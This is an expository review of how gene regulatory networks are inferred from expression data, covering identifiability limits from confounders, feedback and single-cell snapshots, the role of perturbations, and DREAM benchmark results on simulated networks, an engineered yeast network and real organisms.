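Extra assumptions can sometimes replace the experiment. If effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, the variation in the target that the regulator does not explain is independent of the regulator only when the assumed direction of regulation is correct. This also requires that no unmeasured gene acts on both.

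### More unknowns than samples

The *E. coli* expression table in DREAM5 covered 4,297 genes across 805 microarrays. If any gene might affect any other, a linear model of one target gene has 4,296 unknown effects but only 805 equations. Any set of effects that fits the data can therefore vary in at least 3,491 independent directions without worsening the fit.

The same problem arises with three candidate factors and two experiments:

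| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Factor 3 alone, with strength 1, explains the target perfectly, as do factors 1 and 2 together, each with strength 1. The Lasso selects factor 3 because that model has a penalty of 1, while the two-factor model has a penalty of 2. This is a reasonable choice if most genes have few regulators, but if this gene has two, the answer is wrong and the error cannot be detected from the data.

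If the assumption of few regulators holds, it greatly reduces the amount of data needed. In *Decoding Gene Regulatory Networks from Single-Cell RNA Velocity*, Meng and Wang (2026) derive an error bound for a Lasso-type method with K candidate regulators, of which at most *d* are real, and M equations. The part of the bound due to random noise grows roughly as √(*d* log K / M) / κ. Because it depends only on the logarithm of K, going from 296 candidates to 4,296 takes just 47% more equations for the same bound. The bound also depends on κ, which measures how well the experiments distinguish one small set of regulators from another. If two factors rise and fall together in every experiment, κ is zero and the bound is useless.

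### Causes missing from the table

A hidden confounder is an unmeasured cause that acts on two measured genes. Suppose genes A and C each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.64. In a linear model where A acts on C with strength *b* and hidden causes add a covariance *c*, the correlation is *b* + *c*. The effect *b* could be 0.64 with *c* = 0, zero with *c* = 0.64, or −0.2 with *c* = 0.84. Every value of *b* is possible, so the correlation does not determine even the sign of the effect.

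Measuring every gene's mRNA would still leave protein activity unmeasured. When copper activates the *E. coli* transcription factor CueR, the mRNA levels of the genes CueR controls can change together while CueR's own mRNA stays level. A network inference algorithm will then tend to connect these genes to each other, or to another transcription factor whose mRNA responds to the same conditions.

Even a fairly good proxy causes errors. Blum, Heramvand and colleagues show in *Experimental noise cutoff boosts inferability of transcriptional networks in large-scale gene-deletion studies* (2018) that measurement noise on B in the cascade creates a false link from A to C. If the noise has a quarter of B's variance, B's correlations with A and C drop from 0.80 to 0.72, and the partial correlation of A and C given B rises from zero to 0.26. More samples make this false link more statistically significant.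 The same error occurs if the measurement is perfect but B's mRNA tracks its protein only loosely.

Correlations place some constraints on hidden variables. If two factors affect two targets only through a single intermediate, the ratio of the first factor's correlations with the two targets must equal the same ratio for the second factor. For example, if one factor has correlations of 0.63 and 0.45 and the other has 0.56 and 0.40, both ratios are 1.4. Häusler (2024), in *Correlations reveal the hierarchical organization of biological networks with latent variables*, turned this into a statistical test, which assumes that the average response to the intermediate is linear. Using the test to re-rank a list of edges based on plain correlation raised the AUPR on the simulated DREAM5 network by 50%. However, the test can fail when several interdependent factors regulate one target, and in such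 cases it moved false edges up the list.

Non-Gaussian noise also helps less when there are hidden variables. *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2019) shows how to determine whether a causal path connects two measured variables, but also gives an example in which more than one effect size fits the data. Its method can list the possible sizes. The method assumes faithfulness, meaning that two variables are independent only when the graph implies it, never because effects cancel. Gene networks can violate this assumption. If A activates C through B with strength 0.64 and represses C directly with the same strength, A and C are uncorrelated.

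### Feedback loops

Cancellation is a particular risk with feedback. Let A activate B with strength 0.8 while B represses A with strength 0.8:

A = −0.8 B + u_A  
B = 0.8 A + u_B

Raising A by one unit raises B by 0.8, and raising B by one unit lowers A by 0.8, but A and B are uncorrelated if the noise terms u_A and u_B are independent and have equal variance. Any method that works from correlations will therefore report that the two genes are unconnected. If the repression is weaker, at 0.5, the correlation is 0.21. An acyclic model will then show a weak activation whose direction it cannot determine, and it will miss the repression.

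Allowing cycles creates another ambiguity. Data on two genes provide two variances and one covariance, but the model has four parameters to estimate, two effects and two noise variances. Regressing each gene on the other does not resolve the ambiguity, since both coefficients are zero in the first example.

Researchers can recover part of the information by making assumptions about how the steady state arises. *Non-parametric recovery of causal diffusion mechanisms from steady-state observations* (2026) summarises results for linear systems that fluctuate continually under random noise. If the graph is known, the steady state determines every effect as long as no two genes regulate each other directly. If the graph is unknown but acyclic, the sets of indistinguishable graphs are smaller than the classes described by the rule above.

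### Snapshots of single cells

Single-cell data give the whole distribution of cell states, and the hope is that cells at different stages of a process reveal its course. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, examined how far this can work using a balance equation:

∂c/∂t = −∇·(c v) + R c

Here c is the density of cells at each point in the space of expression states, v is their average velocity there, and R is the net rate at which cells appear or disappear through division, death and migration. A single snapshot measures only c.

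The inferred velocity v therefore depends on the assumed R. If the measured cells form a continuous line between two states, they could be entering at either end and dying at the other. Even if v were known, it would be only an average. A slow average flow may come from cells that all move slowly, or from cells that move quickly in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. Some influences, such as a cell's location in the tissue, may not show in its mRNA, so cells with identical measurements may have different futures.

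Rotations are the most serious problem for network inference. The feedback pair above, written as a process in time, is

dA/dt = −A − ωB + noise  
dB/dt = ωA − B + noise

where ω is the strength of both the activation and the repression. With equal noise in the two genes, the cells settle into the same round cloud for every value of ω, including zero. A snapshot of that cloud contains no information about whether the genes regulate each other.

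To get a unique answer, Weinreb and colleagues assume that there are no rotations, so that cells move as if downhill on a landscape. The effect of gene *i* on gene *j* must then equal the effect of *j* on *i*, which rules out negative feedback. The method still worked well at predicting which mature cell types 3,803 blood progenitor cells from mice would form. Its predictions correlated at 0.91 with earlier experiments, excluding one population whose published fates are in dispute. A model can thus predict what cells will become even when its wiring is, in their words, "entirely unrealistic". The method did worse in a simulation where oscillations drove the choice of fate.

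Snapshots at several times can reveal a rotation, provided the population starts away from equilibrium. If every cell begins with A one unit above equilibrium, after one mean mRNA lifetime the average of B has risen to 0.26 for ω = 0.8 but is still zero for ω = 0. Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Identifying Drift, Diffusion, and Causal Structure from Temporal Snapshots* that, for linear dynamics with constant noise, two different systems can produce the same sequence of distributions only if the starting distribution has a kind of rotational symmetry. Even then, almost every system is identifiable.

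The theorem assumes linear dynamics and continuous observation, but experiments sample only a handful of time points, and the dynamics of real cells may not be linear. In *Learning biophysical models of gene regulation with probability flow matching*, Maddu, Chardès and Shelley (2026) fitted models to human blood stem cells sampled on five days between day 2 and day 11. They note that many combinations of regulation and noise match such data equally well, and that models with similar fits can imply quite different dynamics.

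Some measurements capture timing information in a single snapshot. *Inferring gene regulation dynamics from static snapshots of gene expression variability* proposes using fluorescent proteins that mature at different speeds, so that each responds to its upstream signal on a different timescale. RNA velocity needs no added proteins. Newly copied mRNA still contains segments that the cell later cuts out, so a high share of uncut mRNA indicates that the gene's expression is rising.

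Knowing the velocity of every gene is not enough to identify its regulators. In a simulation by Meng and Wang, three regulators with identical time courses act on a target with strengths 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5. Data from unperturbed cells determine only the sum of these strengths, 1.0, so three strengths of one third each would fit equally well. Knocking down two of the regulators separately, to 20% of their activity, makes all three strengths identifiable.

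### What perturbations add

A score that treats each knockout separately cannot tell direct effects from indirect ones, but the sizes of the responses, taken together, can. Suppose that steady-state expression follows

x = Wx + u

where x contains each gene's deviation from its normal level, W_ij is the direct effect of gene *j* on gene *i*, and u contains outside influences, including anything the experimenter does. Then T = (I − W)⁻¹ is again the matrix of total effects, and a push of one unit on gene *j* alone produces the responses in its *j*-th column.

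Take a loop in which A activates B with strength 0.5, B activates C with strength 0.5, and C represses A with strength 1. The experimenter pushes each gene in turn and observes T:

| | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in A | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Change in B | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Change in C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Every push changes every gene, and two of the false edges give responses as large as two of the true ones. Inverting the table gives I − W:

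| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| To B | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| To C | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

Reversing the signs of the off-diagonal entries gives the three true effects and three zeros. The calculation does not assume that the network is sparse or acyclic, and hidden confounders do not bias it because the experimenter's perturbation is independent of them.

In practice, nobody knows how strongly an experiment perturbed its target gene. In *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network*, Brown, Morris and colleagues (2023) therefore divide each response by the change in the perturbed gene itself. Inverting the resulting matrix and rescaling its diagonal to 1 gives the same W.

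Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets*, work out which experiments suffice to identify a linear model. For every ordered pair of genes, at least one experiment must set the first gene and observe the second without setting it. If even one pair lacks such an experiment, there are two different linear models that the data cannot distinguish. Perturbing each gene singly meets the condition, but setting many genes at once takes far fewer experiments. K well-chosen experiments can cover as many genes as there are ways to choose half of K items. Fifteen would be enough for the 4,297 genes of *E. coli*, but each experiment would have to vary about half of the genes independently, which no laboratory can do.

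If noise in real data changes the response of C to A from 0.2 to 0.3, the inversion produces a false direct effect of 0.1 from A to C and raises the effect of B on C to 0.55. Weak knockdowns magnify such errors. If the experiment lowers A by only 0.25 units, dividing by 0.25 turns an error of 0.05 in C into 0.2, nearly as large as the true total effect of 0.25. If the knockdown of A accidentally affects C directly too, A will appear to regulate C.

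If the table omits B, the inversion returns an edge of 0.25 from A to C, which stands for the path through B. If B is in the table but the cell cannot survive without it, experimenters cannot measure a knockout of B. Raising A by one unit then raises B by 0.5 and C by 0.25, and these responses fit any direct effect *a* of A on C and *b* of B on C for which *a* + 0.5*b* = 0.25. Blum and colleagues calculated what share of a network's edges remains identifiable when experimenters can perturb only some of the genes. The hardest networks were those that, like gene networks, have hubs regulating many other genes, because a hub's targets all respond together and it takes further perturbations to tell which respond directly.

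With hundreds of genes, the noisy response matrix may have no usable inverse. Brown and colleagues instead look for an approximate inverse with few non-zero entries, giving less weight to uncertain responses. They applied this method to 788 genes from a Perturb-seq experiment, which disables many genes in a pool of cells and sequences each cell. Of the 620,156 possible effects, 131,155 were statistically significant, and the method reduced these to 10,423 direct edges. This approach again assumes that the network is sparse. On these data, they also approximately ruled out cycles, because the calculation converged better that way. In their simulations, the method missed many edges when effects were small or interventions were weak.

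Perturbing fewer genes can be enough if each experiment provides more than one measurement. Meng and Wang analysed RNA velocity in human retinal cells with 151 different perturbations, dividing the cells by their stage in the cell cycle to get about eight equations per condition. When perturbations were added in random order, a median of 42 made the effects of all 151 candidate regulators formally identifiable. The data still constrained some combinations of effects very weakly, and adding the remaining perturbations increased the information about the most weakly constrained combination almost 400-fold. More equations do not remove errors caused by mistakes in the model. In their simulations, a 10% error in an assumed reaction rate left an error of about 8% in the estimated effects, however many equations they used.

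### Scoring only the edges that the data determine

A benchmark that counts every wrong edge equally also penalises methods for errors that no method could avoid. In *Assessment of Network Inference Methods*, Siegenthaler and Gunawan (2014) re-scored the entries to DREAM4, for which the organisers had simulated five networks of 10 genes and five of 100. Teams received data for a knockout and a partial knockdown of every gene.

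Siegenthaler and Gunawan assume that such data show which genes respond to each perturbation, directly or indirectly, but not by which route. The cascade and the feed-forward loop then look the same: the edges A→B and B→C are certain, while A→C could be present or absent. Applying this reasoning to the 100-gene networks gives the following counts, out of 9,900 candidate edges in each:

| Network | True edges | True edges the data can confirm | Edges the data can neither confirm nor exclude |
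|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 93 | 546 |
| 2 | 249 | 60 | 607 |
| 3 | 195 | 35 | 2,340 |
| 4 | 211 | 38 | 2,278 |
| 5 | 193 | 60 | 893 |

On average, the data could not confirm 71.2% of the true edges. This estimate is pessimistic, as Siegenthaler and Gunawan acknowledge, because it ignores the time series and uses only whether a gene responded, not how much. The same criterion would leave all six possible edges in the three-gene loop above undetermined, although inverting the exact responses recovers every one. The DREAM4 teams had the response sizes, but these were noisy and came from a nonlinear simulation, so the teams could not rely on that inversion.

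Leaving out the undetermined edges changed the rankings most for the small networks, where the old and new rankings correlated at 0.69. One team rose from sixth place to second, and the seventh- and ninth-place teams fell to 20th and 25th. For the 100-gene networks, the correlation was 0.92. The best and worst teams stayed the same in both cases.

Better and poorer methods also made different kinds of errors. Siegenthaler and Gunawan cut each team's list at the true number of edges. On the 100-gene networks, the data could not exclude about 60% of the false edges from the better methods, compared with about 20% of those from the poorer methods. Between 32 and 78 true edges per network were missing from every team's list, so averaging the lists would be unlikely to recover them. Depending on the network, the data could not have confirmed 56% to 86% of these missing edges, but the knockouts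 could have revealed the rest.

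## Tests on simulated and engineered networks with known connections

All the true edges of a simulated network are known, which is not the case for any natural network. In *GeneNetWeaver*, Schaffter, Marbach and Floreano (2011) mention small networks engineered into living cells as one other source of known connections, but only a few of these exist. Simulation can produce any number of networks quickly and cheaply, though the data may not resemble those from a cell.

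### How GeneNetWeaver makes data

The program GeneNetWeaver generated the simulated data for DREAM3, DREAM4 and part of DREAM5. It copies a piece of the known *E. coli* or yeast network, choosing genes that have more connections among themselves than a random group would. Some earlier generators drew random graphs, which lack the modules of real gene networks and their motifs, small wiring patterns that recur more often than expected by chance.

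It then gives each gene *i* two equations, one for its mRNA x_i and one for its protein y_i:

dx_i/dt = m_i f_i(y) − λ_i x_i  
dy_i/dt = r_i x_i − μ_i y_i

Here m_i is the highest rate at which the cell can copy the gene, r_i is the rate at which it makes protein from the mRNA, and λ_i and μ_i are decay rates. The function f_i runs from 0 (gene off) to 1 (fully on) and depends on the concentrations of the gene's transcription factors. A single factor at concentration *y* occupies its binding site with probability

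P = (y/k)ⁿ / [1 + (y/k)ⁿ]

where *k* is the concentration at which the site is occupied half the time and *n* sets how sharply binding responds. With *n* = 2, doubling the concentration from *k* to 2*k* raises P from 0.5 to 0.8, but doubling it again only raises P to 0.94. The value of f_i is the average of the gene's activity with and without the factor, weighted by P. A gene with N factors has 2ᴺ combinations of occupied and empty sites, each with its own activity. It can therefore respond when either of two factors is present, or only when both are.

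The program sets m_i to zero to simulate a knockout and halves it to simulate a knockdown. For a time series, it disturbs the whole network and records the recovery at 21 time points. It can also shift every gene's basal activity slightly and at random to imitate samples from different patients. In DREAM3, the organisers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every mRNA value and withheld the protein levels.

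### DREAM3

The organisers made five networks of 10 genes, five of 50 and five of 100. In each group, two came from *E. coli* and three from yeast. The 100-gene networks had between 119 and 551 true edges among 9,900 candidates. Teams received more complete data than most real laboratories have: a knockout and a knockdown of every gene, plus 4, 23 or 46 time series depending on network size.

Twenty-nine teams submitted a total of 390 networks, and 22 of the teams took part at all three network sizes. In *Revealing strengths and weaknesses of methods for gene network inference*, Marbach, Prill and colleagues (2010) found that 11 of the 29 methods did no better on average than random guessing. Most had a precision below 0.5. Participants' inexperience may explain some of the failures, but well-known practitioners finished at every level of the ranking.

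The number of failures depends on the measure and on the size of the network. Using AUROC alone, Prill and colleagues found no significant result for 26 of 29 teams on the 10-gene networks, 14 of 27 on the 50-gene networks and 8 of 22 on the 100-gene networks. When a network has only ten true edges, even a good method's results are hard to distinguish from luck, so the lower failure rate on large networks does not mean that they are easier.

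The type of method did not predict a team's success. The five leading teams used a statistical model of noise, a dynamic Bayesian network, two kinds of differential equation, and a combination of correlation and mutual information. Other teams used the same approaches without success. The team that used the dynamic Bayesian network came second on the 10- and 50-gene networks but 15th on the 100-gene networks, where its predictions were barely better than chance.

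Averaging the teams' rankings of each edge gave a more dependable result. The average of the top five teams would have won on the 10- and 50-gene networks. The average of all teams, including those at chance level, would have placed second on the 10-gene networks, third on the 50-gene networks and second on the 100-gene networks. But on the 100-gene networks, combining the winner's ranking with any other team's lowered its score.

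### The winner and its noise model

Yip, Alexander and colleagues (2010), in *Improved Reconstruction of In Silico Gene Regulatory Networks*, won at all three sizes. They relied mainly on the knockouts, and their central question was whether a gene's expression had changed by more than noise could explain. To answer it, they needed to know the size of the noise and each gene's true normal level, and could observe neither directly. They estimated both by repeating three steps:

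1. Compare each gene's level in each knockout with its normal level, and mark the pair as a possible regulation if noise would produce so large a change less than 5% of the time.
2. Re-estimate the standard deviation of the noise from the unmarked pairs.
3. Re-estimate each gene's normal level as its average over the knockouts that do not seem to affect it.

Yip and colleagues first listed the pairs with a probability of regulation above 0.99, which requires a change of roughly two and a half standard deviations. The next batches came mostly from differential equations they had fitted to the time series. The table shows the first batch's results on the 100-gene networks, with the AUPR values that Sławek and Arodź (2013) give in *ENNET* for the winner and the runner-up.

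| Network | True edges | Yip's first batch: correct / predicted | AUPR, Yip | AUPR, second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* 1 | 125 | 101 / 410 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| *E. coli* 2 | 119 | 108 / 377 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Yeast 1 | 166 | 118 / 483 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Yeast 2 | 389 | 257 / 656 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Yeast 3 | 551 | 302 / 710 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Across the five networks, the first batch contained 886 of the 1,350 true edges, or 66%, but two-thirds of its predictions were wrong. Noise explains only some of these errors. In the first *E. coli* network, about 98 of the 9,775 absent edges should pass a 1% threshold by chance, but 309 did. Most of the excess presumably comes from indirect regulation, which Yip and colleagues did not try to remove.

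The time series added little. Of the 9,361 predictions in the next five batches, 163 (1.7%) were correct, while 1.0% of all the pairs still available were true edges. Putting the differential equations first on the 10-gene networks gave Yip and colleagues one extra correct prediction. The full calculation for the 100-gene networks took 78 hours on a computing cluster, and the noise model needed only a tiny part of that time.

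An even simpler method, ranking edges by the knockout z-score alone, would have done about as well. Marbach tried it in the *Supporting Information* to the 2010 paper, and it would have come second on the 10-gene networks, first on the 50-gene networks and joint first on the 100-gene networks. The Inferelator team, which had the same knockout data and a far more elaborate model, was the runner-up on the 100-gene networks. Yip and colleagues gathered from conversations at the DREAM conference that other highly ranked teams had put most of their effort into the time series.

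The z-score suited these data in particular. Prill and colleagues note that simulated Gaussian measurement noise was a dominant feature of the data, and they take the result as a reason to explore a data set before choosing an algorithm. DREAM4, a year later, did not use this kind of noise. Sławek and Arodź report that the method of Yip and colleagues finished seventh there, and that its Gaussian assumption is believed to be the reason. The ranking alone cannot confirm this, because the networks and competitors also changed.

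Yip and colleagues assumed noise of the same size for every gene. GeneNetWeaver can also simulate the randomness of molecular events in the cell, and in that model silent genes fluctuate very little while active ones fluctuate more. A single standard deviation would then plausibly be too small for active genes, producing false alarms, and too large for quiet ones, hiding real changes.

Knockout data were still valuable in DREAM4. The winner of its main 100-gene contest, which supplied knockout data, had an average AUPR of 0.37. GENIE3 won a separate contest, in which teams saw only the effects of small random shifts in all genes at once, with an average of 0.19. ENNET, which Sławek and Arodź developed after the answers were public, averages 0.45 on the first contest's data and 0.26 on the second's. These are therefore not blind results, but the gap between the two kinds of data is about as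 wide as it was for the winners.

### Three recurrent errors

Marbach and colleagues also looked at where in a network the methods went wrong. For every motif in the 50- and 100-gene networks, they compared the ranks a method gave to its edges with the ranks it gave to similar edges in general. They found three systematic errors:

- **Fan-out error.** One factor regulates two genes, so their levels rise and fall together, and the method reports an edge between the two genes.
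- **Fan-in error.** Several factors regulate one gene, and the method ranks these edges lower than the edge to a gene with a single regulator.
- **Cascade error.** A regulates B and B regulates C, and the method reports a direct edge from A to C.

A 10-gene yeast network illustrates the cascade error. Nine of the top ten edges that Yip and colleagues predicted were correct. The tenth, in which gene 1 activates gene 9, was wrong because gene 1 raises gene 9's expression only indirectly, by repressing gene 4, which represses gene 9. The only true edge they missed was gene 4's repression of gene 9.

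The fan-in error arises because regulators can compensate for each other's loss. Suppose each activator of a gene independently occupies its site 80% of the time, and any one of them can switch the gene on. With one activator, the gene is on 80% of the time, and deleting the activator silences it. With two, the gene is on 96% of the time, and deleting one lowers this by 16 percentage points. With three, it is on 99.2% of the time, and deleting one lowers this by only 3.2 points. If full activity corresponds to an mRNA level of 1, that last change is smaller than the noise in DREAM3.

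All the methods had this problem, but to very different degrees. In the median case, the fourth-placed method on the 100-gene networks ranked a gene's only regulator above 97% of candidate edges. For genes with nine regulators, the figure was 46%, slightly worse than a random list. The winning method lost much less accuracy on genes with many regulators. Marbach attributes this to its making no assumptions about how regulators combine, whereas other teams mostly assumed a simple, often linear rule that did not match the simulator. The tradeoff was one of the strongest cascade errors in the contest.

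Schaffter and colleagues later ran six methods on new GeneNetWeaver networks and found a similar division. CLR, ARACNE and GENIE3 were prone to the fan-out error. The three methods that score knockouts, which were the plain z-score, the method of Yip and colleagues, and the DREAM4 winner, were prone to the cascade error. ARACNE seemed to make fewer fan-out errors than CLR and GENIE3, but mainly because it was less reliable at finding edges of any kind.

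Teams also tended to make the same mistakes. Prill and colleagues examined the 98 absent edges (1% of the total) that were predicted by the most teams in the first 100-gene *E. coli* network. Of these, 51 were shortcuts along a cascade or links between genes with a common regulator, compared with only 920 of the other 9,677 absent edges. The true edges that all ten of the best teams missed typically led to genes with many regulators, and knocking out the regulator had barely changed the target's expression.

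### A network built in yeast

An engineered network has real molecules and real measurement error, but its builders know how its genes are connected. *A Yeast Synthetic Network for In Vivo Assessment* (Cantone, Marucci and colleagues, 2009) describes IRMA, a network built in baker's yeast by inserting new combinations of promoters and genes into the chromosomes. Its five genes regulate each other, the yeast's own genes hardly affect it, and small molecules added to the culture can stimulate it.

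IRMA became the third challenge of DREAM2 in 2007. Participants received two time series of the five genes' mRNA after stimulation, one with 15 measurements three minutes apart and the other with 11 taken five minutes apart. None of the entries accurately recovered the network. Mazur, Ritter and colleagues (2009) list the best scores in *Reconstructing nonlinear dynamic models of gene regulation using stochastic sampling*. When edge sign did not count, the best AUPR was 0.55 and the best AUROC 0.73. For activating edges alone the best AUPR was 0.72, but for repressing edges it was 0.14. These scores are less impressive than they would be for a genome, because five genes have only 20 possible edges and a random list will contain many true ones near the top.

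Simple methods again did well. One DREAM2 team, whom Marbach quotes, entered both plain and partial correlation in this challenge and in one on the targets of a human transcription factor. Plain correlation "completely outperformed" partial correlation, and the team suspected that partial correlation depends more on its assumptions being right.

In their own analysis after the contest, Mazur and colleagues fitted nonlinear differential equations, sampling many possible sets of parameters instead of looking for a single best fit. They first tested the method on data simulated from the IRMA wiring with the same equations they were fitting. With 40 time points and no noise, they got an AUPR of 0.52, compared with 0.14 for guessing, under stricter scoring that also required the right sign. The method therefore got many edges wrong even with the correct model and clean data.

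On the first real time series, the average of the sampled models was no better than guessing. The single most probable model reached 0.26. This model reproduced the general course of the measurements well, so a good fit did not mean that the inferred connections were correct. Mazur and colleagues found several separate groups of models that fitted the data and concluded that choosing between them would require further experiments.

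Their most probable model also contained many genes that regulated themselves, which no gene in the reference network does. Removing these self-regulation edges raises the AUPR under the DREAM2 scoring without signs from 0.30 to 0.57, just above the best entry, although a contestant in 2007 would not have known to remove them.

### Adding one fault at a time

Benchmarks on real single-cell data have often found that plain correlation does as well as causal methods, which try to separate direct effects from indirect ones. Because real data have many faults at once, these benchmarks can't show which fault is responsible. In *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) simulated the faults separately. Their networks had 25 genes and usually 800 cells, with linear effects and Gaussian noise. Starting from clean data, they changed one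 of seven conditions at a time, in five steps, and ran six methods on ten data sets per step. Including a repeat with nonlinear effects and a set of runs that combined three of the conditions, there were 6,120 runs.

The three causal methods were NOTEARS, the PC algorithm (which deletes edges step by step using partial correlation) and GES (which searches greedily for the best-scoring Bayesian network). The table gives the AUPR without regard to edge direction, for clean data and for the most severe setting of two faults. The values for faulty data are the clean scores minus the reported losses.

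| Method | Clean data | 80% of values set to zero | 16 hidden confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| GES | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| PC | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| GENIE3 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Mutual information | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The causal methods were clearly better on clean data, but they lost their advantage when 80% of the values were set to zero to imitate the mRNA that a single-cell experiment misses. Pearson correlation then scored highest, but its lead was smaller than the standard error, so the result is closer to a four-way tie than to a win. Mutual information's score fell almost to chance level, about 0.10 in these networks, because most genes had the same value in most cells. GENIE3 had a similar problem because its trees need differences in expression to split on.

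Hidden confounders lowered every method's scores, and lowered those of the causal methods slightly more. The gap between the best and worst scores narrowed from 0.18 to about 0.10. Mixing in cells with a different network brought every method's score to between 0.50 and 0.57. When confounding is suspected, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues recommend experiments that intervene on genes.

The ranking changed again when faults were combined. NOTEARS performed best wherever few values were missing. With heavy dropout, correlation tended to perform best in sparse networks and GES in dense ones. Combined faults reduced performance by less than the sum of their separate effects, partly because a method already performing at chance level due to dropout can't get much worse.

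Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues chose a simulator that favours causal methods, so that a mismatched model could not explain the methods' failures. This choice makes the high scores on clean data less informative. Every gene receives noise of the same variance, so variance tends to accumulate down the network, which suits NOTEARS. Their version of GES also uses variance to order the genes.

NOTEARS still scored 0.92 in the feedback test, but the added feedback was weak. Predictions were also scored against the original network without the feedback, so a method lost nothing by missing the loops. In the dropout test on the linear simulation, each gene's average is zero, so setting a low value to zero raises it to the average, whereas a missed mRNA in a real experiment lowers the value to the bottom of the scale. It is therefore uncertain how far the exact dropout figures apply to real cells.

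### Do simulators favour the methods they test?

Simulators and inference methods both make assumptions about gene regulation, and a method will appear accurate if its assumptions match the simulator's. GeneNetWeaver's assumptions only partly match those of the methods tested on it. It models regulation as nonlinear and treats mRNA and protein separately, and the DREAM3 networks had about equal amounts of independent and cooperative regulation so that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model would have an advantage. Most teams' assumptions about regulation were therefore wrong for these data, as they would be for a real cell.

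In other respects the simulated problem is much easier than the real one. At steady state the protein equation gives y_i = (r_i/μ_i) x_i, so a factor's mRNA is proportional to its protein, apart from noise. No factor in the simulator needs a signal to become active, as CueR does. The simulator also leaves out chromatin and regulation after the mRNA is made. Because it simulates only the genes it has copied, the expression table includes every regulator in the network, and regulators outside the module cannot act as hidden confounders.

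Marbach and colleagues argue from this that methods which fail in simulation will probably do even worse on real networks. The argument is strongest for errors caused by the network's structure, such as the cascade error, since cells contain cascades too. It is weaker for methods that were given unsuitable data. Linear models, for example, are good approximations only for small disturbances, and Marbach and colleagues acknowledge that even the DREAM3 knockdowns, which halved a gene's rate of transcription, may have been too strong for these models.

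Success in simulation is weaker evidence, and a ranking of successful methods is weaker still, as the reported fall from first place to seventh suggests. In DREAM5, where teams worked on both simulated and real data, the three leading methods had AUPRs of 0.25 to 0.30 on the simulated network and at most 0.12 on the real ones.

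## DREAM5: blind tests on bacteria and yeast

The 2010 round of DREAM tested inference methods on both simulated data and measurements from real organisms. Twenty-nine teams entered, and the organisers ran six widely used tools themselves, including CLR and ARACNE, for a total of 35 methods. Marbach and colleagues published the results in 2012.

### The data and the reference edges

Each team received four expression tables with coded gene names. Three came from public microarray collections for *E. coli*, the baker's yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, and *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that infects people. GeneNetWeaver produced the fourth from a copy of the known *E. coli* network with 10% random edges added.

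| | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast | *S. aureus* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible regulators | 195 | 296 | 183 | 90 |
| Genes | 1,643 | 4,297 | 5,667 | 2,677 |
| Microarrays | 805 | 805 | 536 | 160 |
| Experimental conditions | 487 | 487 | 321 | 53 |
| Reference edges | 4,012 | 2,066 | 3,940 | none |

The edge counts come from Haury and colleagues, who entered the contest with TIGRESS. They list 3,940 edges for yeast, but Marbach and colleagues give that number for the simulated network.

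For *E. coli*, the organisers scored predictions against the well-supported interactions in RegulonDB. For yeast, they counted an edge as true only if a genome-wide experiment had found the transcription factor bound near the gene and related yeast species had kept the factor's binding sequence there. They also considered looser references, including one based on deleting transcription factors, but reported their main results with the strictest. They could not score the *S. aureus* network because too few of its interactions were known.

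### Scores by organism

Haury and colleagues list the AUPR of the three leading teams and two of the standard tools on each network, along with the overall score that decided the ranking:

| Method | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 0.291 | 0.093 | 0.021 | 40.3 |
| ANOVA-based method | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.022 | 34.0 |
| TIGRESS | 0.301 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 31.1 |
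| CLR | 0.255 | 0.075 | 0.021 | 20.5 |
| ARACNE | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.018 | 9.2 |

True edges make up about 1.3% of the candidates in the simulated network, so an AUPR of 0.30 is more than twenty times what a random list would get. On *E. coli*, each method scored only a quarter to a half of what it did on the simulated network. On yeast, ARACNE had an AUROC of 0.504, almost exactly what chance would give, so its AUPR of 0.018 must be close to that of a random list. The other four methods had barely higher AUPRs. GENIE3's yeast score corresponds to a typical *p*-value of 0.04, and TIGRESS's to 0.08.

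The overall ranking depended heavily on the simulated network, where GENIE3 earned 87% of its points. On the two real organisms alone, the ANOVA-based method scored three times as high as GENIE3.

The *E. coli* result seems to hold beyond one data set. Haury and colleagues also ran four methods on the 907 microarrays and 3,812 known interactions that Faith and colleagues had used to test CLR, and got AUPRs between 0.05 and 0.08. Another decade of work did not change much. In *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks through robust precision matrix estimation*, Passemiers, Moreau and Raimondi (2022) compared newer methods on the DREAM5 data. The best AUPR on the simulated network had risen to 0.44, but it was still about 0.11 on *E. coli* and no higher than 0.028 on yeast. Even the improvement on the simulated network is not a blind result, because the answers had been public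 for years and developers could tune their methods to these networks.

### Why yeast was harder

Most methods assume that a transcription factor's mRNA level rises and falls with those of its targets. Marbach and colleagues found that this is true in *E. coli* but not in yeast. If a factor correlates no better with its targets than with other genes, refining the statistics will not identify the targets.

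They attribute the difference to yeast being a eukaryote, an organism whose cells have a nucleus. Eukaryotes control more of a factor's activity after its mRNA is made, so the mRNA level is a poorer guide to that activity. They conclude that accurate networks for such organisms will also need other data, such as promoter sequences, binding measurements and chromatin state.

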